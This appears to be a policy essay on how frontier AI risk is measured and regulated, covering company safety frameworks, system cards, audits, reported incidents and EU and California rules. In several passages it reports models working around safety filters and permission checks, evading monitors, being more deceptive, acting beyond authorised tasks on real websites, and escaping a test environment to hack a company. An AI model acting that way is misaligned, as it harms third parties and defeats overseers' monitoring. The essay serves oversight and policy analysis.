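*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. No company stated the risk it would tolerate as both a probability and a severity, and some stated only the severity. OpenAI, for example, counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but didn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. A company willing to accept a one in 100 chance of such harm per year could have published the same definition as a company willing to accept only one in a million.

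Numerical capability thresholds were rare too. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on this criterion, usually because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. OpenAI did better by setting its threshold for self-improving AI at one model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company scored above 10 per cent on numerical limits for safeguards against misuse. None had committed, for instance, to keeping the success rate of jailbreaks below 1 per cent.

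These results also help to distinguish what companies can't do from what they haven't done. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. The median score for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20 per cent, and matching the best would raise it to 75. The median for analysing and evaluating risk would rise only from 17 to 39 per cent. Companies could therefore make up about two-thirds of the median shortfall in governance by copying one another, but only about a quarter in risk analysis. Inability can't explain the part they could copy, but it may explain much of the rest, which suggests that missing methods are a bigger obstacle in risk analysis than in governance.

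Providers have less excuse for not setting limits on jailbreaks. FAR.AI's researchers, working from outside the companies, measured how many of 1,000 random attacks broke the safeguards of four leading models, so a provider could certainly set a limit on such a rate. The limit would cover only known attacks, but others could check whether the provider met it. Companies may also have a legal reason to stay vague. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, and a promise to keep jailbreaks below 1 per cent would give the state a specific violation to prove.

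SaferAI staff wrote the study, and they measured companies against a standard that three of them had helped devise. They scored what companies had written, which may differ from what companies do. Some of the documents have since changed. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

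### What system cards and risk reports state

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, describing its tests and safeguards, and a periodic risk report covering all its models. One risk it assesses is that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers didn't intend, will contribute to a catastrophe. The series began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). A report on Claude Opus 4.6 came next, followed by the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview.

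| Date | Models | Anthropic's stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | All models as of 15 July | Low |
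| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

The summary of the June system card at first rated the risk "low". Anthropic (2026) changed this to "very low" to match the detailed section. Neither grade came with a probability, so readers could have noticed the clerical error only by comparing the two passages, not by checking the grade against the evidence. Other fields define such terms numerically. The UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for a probability of at most 10 per cent, while American intelligence agencies use it for 5 to 20 per cent. Anthropic presumably means a far lower probability, since a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe would be alarming, but readers can't tell whether it means one in 1,000 or one in a million.

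In August, Anthropic raised its risk grade from "very low" to "low" because incidents in its cybersecurity tests had left it less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Allowing for this doubt is sensible, but the grade now combines the estimated risk with Anthropic's confidence in the estimate, which Frank Knight's manufacturer kept apart. Anthropic could report the two separately without any new research.

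Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a great many measurements over more than 200 pages. The two are the same model, but Fable, the public version, has stronger safeguards. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero. Anthropic treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and judges that its safeguards keep the catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". The test scores can't establish that level of risk, because they come from the model without its safeguards.

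A capability threshold can also be less firm than it looks. In a test of running influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range for Anthropic's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people and was no longer informative now that models had become too good at it. Both reasons are fair, but a test doesn't restrict a company much if the company can set it aside after its model reaches the threshold.

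The system card's closest equivalent to a failure rate comes from monitoring the model's use inside Anthropic. The monitors caught it working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or starting helper agents with the checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs they reviewed. This counts only the cases they caught, so if they missed half, the true rate would be twice as high. Anthropic's own tests show that misses are possible. In one, the model completed a hidden side task undetected in about 14 to 22 per cent of attempts, depending on whether it could reason before acting. Anthropic had told the model to try, so this isn't the rate at which monitors miss spontaneous misbehaviour, which is what would be needed to correct the 0.01 per cent.

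OpenAI mostly compares its models with earlier ones. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as more resistant to jailbreaks and better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often. But OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor and could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. If each model misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the monitors caught 80 cases with the old model but only 40 with the new one, the number of flags would halve even though behaviour hadn't improved. Missed cases probably don't explain the whole drop, since other tests also indicated better alignment, but the comparison is hard to interpret without the miss rate for each model.

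Before the launch, OpenAI had promised to be transparent about "what risks remain". Its admission about monitoring partly keeps that promise and is more useful than a reassuring grade would have been, but a regulator still can't determine from it how large the remaining risk is.

Some gaps in these documents clearly exist because the provider couldn't measure something. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August report that it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, "Model 2", because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability. Other gaps exist because the provider chose not to publish what it had. The public version of the same report leaves out many of Anthropic's early indicators of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, because Anthropic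 considers them sensitive. There may be good reasons for this, but outsiders can't check a judgment that depends on those indicators.

### What auditors can see

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as any customer can. Deeper access may include the model's full written reasoning, a version without safeguards, its internal activity, its weights, or records of its training. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. In 2025 Che and colleagues tested this by attacking models through their weights and internal activity as well as through prompts. They found that the success rate of the deeper attacks gave a cautious estimate of how often new prompt attacks would succeed. They also found that 16 steps of further training could undo leading methods of removing dangerous knowledge, so an auditor who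 saw only the outputs might have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes several drawbacks of deeper access. Providers worry about theft and misuse. There is also a less familiar problem that the paper calls "mutual privacy". The provider wants to hide its designs from the auditor, and the auditor wants to hide its test questions from the provider, which could otherwise train the model to pass. Researchers have proposed secure computing environments that would protect both, but they have done little work on the problem.

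METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, had more than black-box access when it examined Mythos 5.1 before release. Over ten business days, it could query the model and read its reasoning. It also received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed an Anthropic employee. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but it ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic. It said its work wasn't meant to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

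An auditor can contribute even without producing a number, as an earlier METR review shows. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of employees who used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its framing, small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

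Small surveys are weak evidence for the same reason that small test sets are. If a company asks 20 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace them, and all say no, as many as 14 per cent of its staff might still think it could. Even a unanimous survey of the whole staff would show only what they believe. METR mentions its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

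METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's grade on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. That evidence is reasonable, but a provider can't have it when deciding whether to release a model.

Other outsiders have had to work from documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were, and didn't test the models. Such a review can identify missing information, but a fully transparent card may still be wrong about the model.

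Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to using independent outside evaluators before release, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to a reference model or they can't find qualified evaluators. After release, they commit to giving such evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This access would remove some of the obstacles to a good audit, but it wouldn't automatically include the weights, which auditors would need to repeat Che and colleagues' deeper attacks.

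### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with full access may still lack independence. *Open Problems* summarises studies of early AI audits, which found that many "external" assessments were only partly external. The developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results. Assessors working under these terms may also prefer quick numerical tests to slower studies of how a system affects people.

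The power to choose an auditor and suppress results can make a favourable audit nearly worthless, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of five auditors has a 10 per cent chance of missing a serious fault, independently of the others. A provider that hires one and publishes the result has a 10 per cent chance of getting a clean audit for a faulty model. If it can hire them one after another and publish only the first clean result, the chance rises to

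1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41

or 41 per cent. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has done this. But none of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had committed itself to leaving outside evaluators' findings alone, so a reader of a clean audit usually can't rule it out.

Providers choose their testers, partly because few organisations have the necessary expertise and computing equipment. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and "select AI safety organizations". Proposed remedies include paying auditors from a common fund, having a regulator assign them from a rotating list, and giving them a legal right to publish critical findings. Rotation won't help much while only a handful of organisations can do the work. OpenAI now supports two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent safety assessment and standards for AI auditors.

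Companies can also set up internal checks. Signatories to the EU GPAI Code of Practice must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and assuring risk to specific people, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). This would be a real change for many companies, since seven of the twelve frameworks from 2025 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Internal auditors can see everything, but they are employed by the company they are checking.

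### Assessments and events

In late September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Shelving a nearly finished model is expensive, so the decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can detect problems and that the company sometimes acts on them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

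The episode doesn't show how often the tests work. That rate is the number of unsafe models the tests stopped divided by the number of unsafe models tested, and the second number is unknown. If one company stops three of four unsafe models and another stops three of twelve, both have shelved three models, but the first company's tests catch 75 per cent of unsafe models and the second's only 25 per cent. Unsafe models that pass the tests will become apparent only if they cause harm and somebody traces the harm back to them.

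Two weeks later, on 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, including on some sites run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, where it was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

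These cases don't yield a rate either. To calculate one, outsiders would need to know how many chances the models had to do something similar and how many incidents Anthropic hasn't found. If incidents take two months to discover, any count will miss most of those from the last two months.

Anthropic could estimate how many incidents it has missed by having two teams search the same records independently. Suppose one team finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's incidents, so it probably found about a quarter of all incidents, which suggests a total of 60. Together the teams found 30 different incidents, so about 30 more would remain unfound. Ecologists use this method to count animals. The estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same well-hidden incidents, but it would be better than treating the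 number found as the number that occurred. The method also requires access to the full records, which only the provider can grant.

An assessment can also be wrong because a safeguard wasn't running. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons didn't run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in its August risk report. Suppose a filter stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests but is switched off for 2 per cent of them. The share that gets through is

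0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.0298

or nearly three times the 1 per cent that a test of the filter would suggest. Contractors are probably less likely than the public to want a biological weapon, so the actual increase in risk may have been small. But even a flawless test of the filter could not have revealed the gap.

The most widely reported incident of the year came from an internal evaluation, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this incident as one reason to strengthen the company's safeguards and slow its development. An estimate of the risk after release would have left out this harm, because the model had not been released.

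### What the EU has asked for

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, infers that the Office expects them to have worked out which rules apply to them, prepared their documents, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. A provider could do all of this without estimating its models' residual risk.

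The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. A count of incidents would give the numerator of a failure rate, but the Commission would also need the number of test runs and some idea of what the companies' monitors miss.

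On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. An investigation could give officials access to records that no voluntary auditor has seen. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers tests on unreleased models. If they are right, the Commission might have no power over the incidents that prompted its questions.

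Three civil-society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, complain in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims, including those about computing use and evaluation results. Uuk says the enforcement steps they have in mind range from evaluations by the Commission to fines and removal from the market. Verification would help where the obstacle is lack of access or providers' unwillingness to cooperate. But regulators could confirm that a model scored 0.81 on a virology task and still not know how likely somebody is to use it to start an epidemic.

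### Judging without a number

Defenders of current practice can reply that releasing a model doesn't require a numerical probability. If a harm requires several steps, and attackers can't manage one of them without help that the model can't give, the model adds little risk, however much it helps with the other steps. METR used roughly this reasoning when it agreed with Anthropic about automated research. The argument is sound, but it gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic already treats its models as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons, so it has to rely on its safeguards for that risk.

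A safety case sets out such reasoning as a structured argument supported by evidence. Anthropic's case on misalignment has eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. When Mythos 5.1 did better than earlier models on one test of covert action, Anthropic could state which claim this affected and explain why the claim still held, partly because the company had strengthened its monitoring. Critics can dispute that explanation, which they could not do if the company had only called the risk "low".

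The strength of a safety case depends heavily on whether its conclusion needs all of its claims or only some of them. If it needs eight independent claims, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all eight are true is only 66 per cent. If either of two independent claims is enough, and each is 90 per cent likely to be true, the chance that at least one is true is 99 per cent. Anthropic says that several of its claims have more than one line of support, which helps, but a single error, such as overrating the monitors, could weaken several lines at once.

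*Open Problems* raises a more basic doubt about safety cases, which engineers developed for mature systems with well-understood hazards. A safety case can't rule out a risk that nobody has listed, and it may create a false sense of safety when the technology is changing fast. OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

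The practice is also young. Aviation and nuclear power developed their methods over decades, partly by learning from accidents, while most AI companies wrote their first safety frameworks after 2023. Providers therefore have a good excuse for lacking a way to estimate how often unknown jailbreaks will succeed. But they could already use existing methods to publish what probability "very low" stands for and how much serious misbehaviour a monitor misses in tests, so inexperience is a poor excuse for omitting these figures.

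## How to regulate when residual risk has no reliable number

If nobody can give a defensible figure for a model's residual risk, that alone doesn't settle whether lawmakers should act. People who doubt that this risk can be measured have variously concluded that lawmakers should wait for better evidence, regulate now, or stop basing regulation on risk. Each conclusion also depends on assumptions about how reversible the harm is, what the rules would cost, and how quickly people are learning about the risks.

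### Three conclusions from the same doubt

The case for waiting is that rules written before anyone understands a danger will probably target the wrong thing and be hard to repeal. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises that state's disclosure law for "building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". Waiting for risks to be demonstrated assumes that the demonstrations will come soon and that the harm they involve will be small or repairable. Reason still sees value in requiring disclosure in the meantime, partly because it produces information.

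Diab concludes the opposite, because the remaining risk is substantial and waiting may not make it any clearer. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), an article on rare, large-scale harms from AI, the legal scholar Noam Kolt gives two more reasons. Compensation cannot undo some harms, and preventing them leaves lawmakers free to choose different rules later. Kolt also cites David Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody can foresee what needs changing, and by the time the need is obvious, change is slow and expensive. The dilemma only partly supports acting early, because it implies that early lawmakers don't know what to fix.

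Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues for a different kind of regulation, because risk-based rules depend on regulators being able to list harms in advance and on companies not changing their behaviour in ways that defeat the rules. In Paz's example, a regulator imposes strict duties on hiring software, and companies respond by splitting it into parts that each escape the high-risk category. Suppose an applicant has to pass three such parts, and each passes women at 90 per cent of the men's rate. An auditor who accepts any ratio above 80 per cent would approve every part, but women would get through the whole process at only 73 per cent of the men's rate.

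Paz proposes that regulators simulate such responses beforehand, treat every rule as provisional, watch the results and be ready to withdraw rules that fail. The hiring example is invented, and Paz cites no real case for the claim that the pattern keeps recurring. Regulators would also need some measure of the harm to tell whether a rule has failed. The proposal therefore moves measurement from before release to afterwards, which works only for harms that show up quickly and can be reversed.

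*Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says that managing a risk requires defining the harm, detecting it and designing an instrument against it. Developers of language models can't define the harms from uses they haven't imagined, so their risk management covers only harms they already know. For the rest, the essay recommends comparing the worst case of releasing a model with the worst case of withholding it, including the benefits that people would lose. It supports blocking a release when "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent, but gives no test for when that is, so people with opposite views about AI could both accept this standard.

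| Conclusion | Harm in the meantime | Cost of acting | Speed of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Small or repairable | High, or hard to reverse | Fast enough to be worth the delay |
| Regulate now | Substantial, perhaps irreversible | Low enough to justify on a rough estimate | Slow if lawmakers only wait |
| Make provisional rules (Paz) | Visible and reversible | Low, including the cost of changing the rules | Fast once the rules are in force |
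| Compare worst cases (AEI) | Possibly catastrophic | Possibly very high, through lost benefits | Too slow to supply probabilities in time |

### When a range is enough

As an illustration, suppose a model could cause a loss of €10 billion, and experts can say only that the yearly probability is between 0.01 and 1 per cent. The expected loss is then between €1 million and €100 million a year, and a measure that halves the risk saves between €0.5 million and €50 million. If the measure costs €0.3 million a year, it is worth adopting whatever the true probability is. At €60 million it is never worth adopting, at least on expected losses alone. At €5 million the answer depends on the missing number, but the regulator needs to know only whether the probability is above or below 0.1 per cent, because

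0.5 × 0.001 × €10 billion = €5 million

The example can also show when waiting makes sense. Suppose the true probability is either 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, and a year of research will reveal which. At the higher probability, the €5 million measure gains €45 million a year after its cost. At the lower one, it loses €4.5 million a year. If the regulator can repeal the measure when the results arrive, it should adopt it now as long as the higher probability has at least a one in 11 chance of being correct. But if the measure must stay in place for ten years, adopting it by mistake could cost €45 million, as much as a year's delay would cost if the higher probability were correct. The regulator should then act now only if the higher probability is more likely to be correct than the lower one.

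If the research would never settle the matter, waiting gains nothing, and the required chance falls back to one in 11 even for the ten-year measure. Diab's premise that the doubt will persist therefore strengthens the case for acting now. The case for waiting is strongest when rules are expensive and hard to repeal, and weak when they are cheap or temporary. All these calculations use expected losses, which understate the case for regulation if the loss would be irreparable.

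### Precaution and the worst case

Teichmann describes the precautionary principle as the view that people should avoid an action that may cause severe harm when the science is uncertain, and sees the AI Act's outright bans as an application of it. Kolt objects that the principle gives too little weight to what people lose by not using a technology, and that intervention can also do harm. Some pandemic lockdowns, for example, reduced access to healthcare.

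Kolt prefers the maximin rule, under which a regulator chooses "the policy with the best worst-case outcome". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has examined the rule in most detail, considers it a poor guide to most policy but useful when nobody can assign probabilities, a condition known as Knightian uncertainty.

In the example above, strict maximin would reject a measure that is worth its cost at every probability in the range. The measure halves the probability of a €10 billion loss but does not reduce the size of that loss, so its cost makes the worst case €0.3 million worse. Maximin favours only measures that make the worst outcome smaller or impossible, such as keeping a model away from the controls of a power grid. Kolt's looser recommendation, that regulators should put more weight on worst cases when they compare costs and benefits, avoids this problem.

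### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

A compute trigger requires the least measurement, since a provider only has to count operations. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend using compute only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. A capability threshold is closer to the risk and should determine when a provider has to add safeguards. A risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm directly, would be better in principle, but they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for this.

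One proposal is to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. In a hypothetical example, a regulator tolerates a one in 10,000 chance per year that someone succeeds in a certain kind of attack with a model's help. Experts expect ten groups a year to try, so each attempt can have at most a one in 100,000 chance of success. The capability threshold is set at the test score where the experts think a model would raise the chance to that level. If 100 groups actually try, the threshold permits ten times the tolerated risk.

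The method still depends on a number that has no reliable estimate, but the number is now explicit, so anyone who disagrees with it can recalculate with a different one. They couldn't do this with a threshold of "meaningful uplift", the phrase in several company frameworks. The method would also let a regulator set thresholds for hacking and biology at the same level of risk, whereas thresholds chosen separately may allow far more danger in one field than in the other.

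Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. Crossing a threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or the regulator, or to run more tests. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to see the results and then decide that the risk is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that no single assessor can easily steer the overall estimate.

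The regulator also has to decide how many dangers one limit covers. American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. An AI regulator that set a separate limit for each scenario would have to check the total risk those limits allowed.

Even with better estimates, someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the tolerated yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose a figure for AI, although companies implicitly choose one whenever they release a model.

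### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law limits risk partly through a principle called ALARP, which relies less on absolute numbers. It requires a company to make a risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Regulators often combine this with an upper limit, above which the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and a lower limit, below which the company need do nothing more.

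In Teichmann's reading of the AI Act's tiers, banned practices are above the upper limit, minimal-risk systems are below the lower one, and providers of high-risk systems must keep reducing the risk. This is an interpretation, because Article 9 requires the residual risk to be acceptable and contains no test of gross disproportion.

The duty requires a provider to know what the next safeguard would cost and how much harm it would prevent. This is easier than estimating total risk, but it can still be too hard. In the €10 billion example, a measure costing €5 million would prevent between €0.5 million and €50 million of harm. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, the provider must adopt the measure even at the lowest estimate, where the cost is exactly ten times the benefit. The rule's bias towards safety therefore settles the decision without a precise estimate.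 If the measure cost €20 million, the decision would depend on where in the range the benefit fell.

A duty to use state-of-the-art safeguards requires no risk estimate, because an inspector only has to compare the provider's safeguards with the best available. But a provider that installs the industry's best filter has met this duty even if the filter lets one skilled attacker in ten through, however great the remaining danger. Critics of ALARP cited by Koessler and colleagues also call it vague and say that it can lead to harmful risk aversion and stifle innovation. A regulator still needs an absolute risk estimate to tell whether a risk exceeds ALARP's upper limit, although ALARP was supposed to make such estimates less important.

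### Approval before release

Under disclosure laws, a provider may release a model unless somebody has a reason to stop it. Approval reverses this, so that a lack of evidence keeps the model off the market. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out such a scheme, based mainly on how the FAA certifies types of aircraft:

1. A company that plans to train a model above a compute threshold applies for permission to train it, with estimates of how its capabilities will develop.
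2. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for release, and the company plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions under which the company may release it, and the safety measures it must continue afterwards.

The regulator never has to calculate an overall probability of harm, but the scheme works only if the list includes the right requirements. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common drug after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress then required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe. That worked because a known toxicity test would have revealed the poison,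 whereas no comparable test reveals whether someone will use a language model to start an epidemic.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges the problem. Two of its five main challenges are writing a complete list of requirements and devising reliable experiments for them. The others are companies using unapproved models internally, a compute threshold that may not filter out safe models, and the burden on American innovation.

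Even with a complete list, the tests would pass some dangerous models and fail some safe ones. Suppose five of 100 models are dangerous, and the tests fail 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the safe ones. The regulator would block four dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones, and certify one dangerous model. Whether that result is worthwhile depends on how much harm the four blocked dangerous models would have done, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

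### Disclosure and incident reports in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, aims instead to produce the evidence that lawmakers lack. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

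California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that there are about five to eight of these. According to the text in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outsiders took part in the assessments.

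The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition puts numbers on the severity but not on the probability. Companies set their own capability thresholds, and the law sets no limit that a model must stay below. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, so a company can call a risk "very low", turn out to be wrong and still have complied.

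In September 2026, OpenAI and a watchdog group, the Midas Project, disagreed over whether OpenAI had complied with California's AI safety law. OpenAI's framework under the law promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project found no such tiers for the models released since. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. The Midas Project could notice that the tiers were missing only because OpenAI had published its promise. Even if OpenAI had published the tiers, the group would have had no way to tell whether they were right.

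ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law ensures only that companies disclose their intentions. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company subject to its main duties. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have included mandatory audits and a power to prohibit deployment.

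The law's duty to report incidents should produce better evidence than the frameworks do, but it covers very few incidents. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. All but one of the kinds of incident covered involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

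In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company has since asked the state to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Kolt had pointed out the same gap two years earlier, noting that a database existed for incidents with deployed AI but not for those during research and development.

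The narrow definition undermines the law's purpose, because regulators learn much faster from frequent, minor incidents than from rare disasters. Suppose AI companies have 60 near misses a year and one deadly incident every five years, and a new safeguard halves both rates. The fall from 60 near misses to 30 would be obvious within a year. If the state counted only deadly incidents, the rule of three implies that it would need 15 years without one just to show that the rate had fallen below one every five years.

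### Staged release and recall

A provider can also learn about a model by releasing it to a few users first and expanding only if nothing goes wrong. It then has to measure how often failures occur and how quickly it notices them. Suppose a model that will answer a billion queries a day starts with 1 per cent of that traffic. A failure that happens once in a million queries will occur about ten times a day, so the provider can find it within the first week. One that happens once in a billion will take about 100 days to appear.

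Staged release is much weaker against misuse. Someone with a new jailbreak has no reason to use it while the provider is closely watching a small group of users, and can save it for the full release. It also works only if the provider can withdraw the model, which is impossible once the weights are published. Even a quick withdrawal can't undo some harms, such as an epidemic.

### Liability and insurance

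Under liability law, a court does the measuring after the harm occurs, but a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to estimate the risk honestly beforehand, at least for its own use. This incentive fails when the harm exceeds what the company can pay.

Suppose the €10 billion loss has a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring each year, and the provider has total assets of €2 billion. A safeguard that halves the risk and costs €3 million a year would save society an average of €5 million a year. It would save the provider only €1 million a year, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose, so the provider has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. Victims also have to prove that the model caused the harm, which may be difficult if the attacker used several models and a library.

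*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws lessons from nuclear power, where the damage from an accident can also exceed what ordinary compensation could cover. In the United States, reactor operators must carry private insurance, and after a large accident they all contribute to a common fund. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, which is also the limit of the industry's liability. The Japanese government's estimates of the cost of the Fukushima accident are well over $100 billion, so the public would bear most of the loss from an American accident on that scale.

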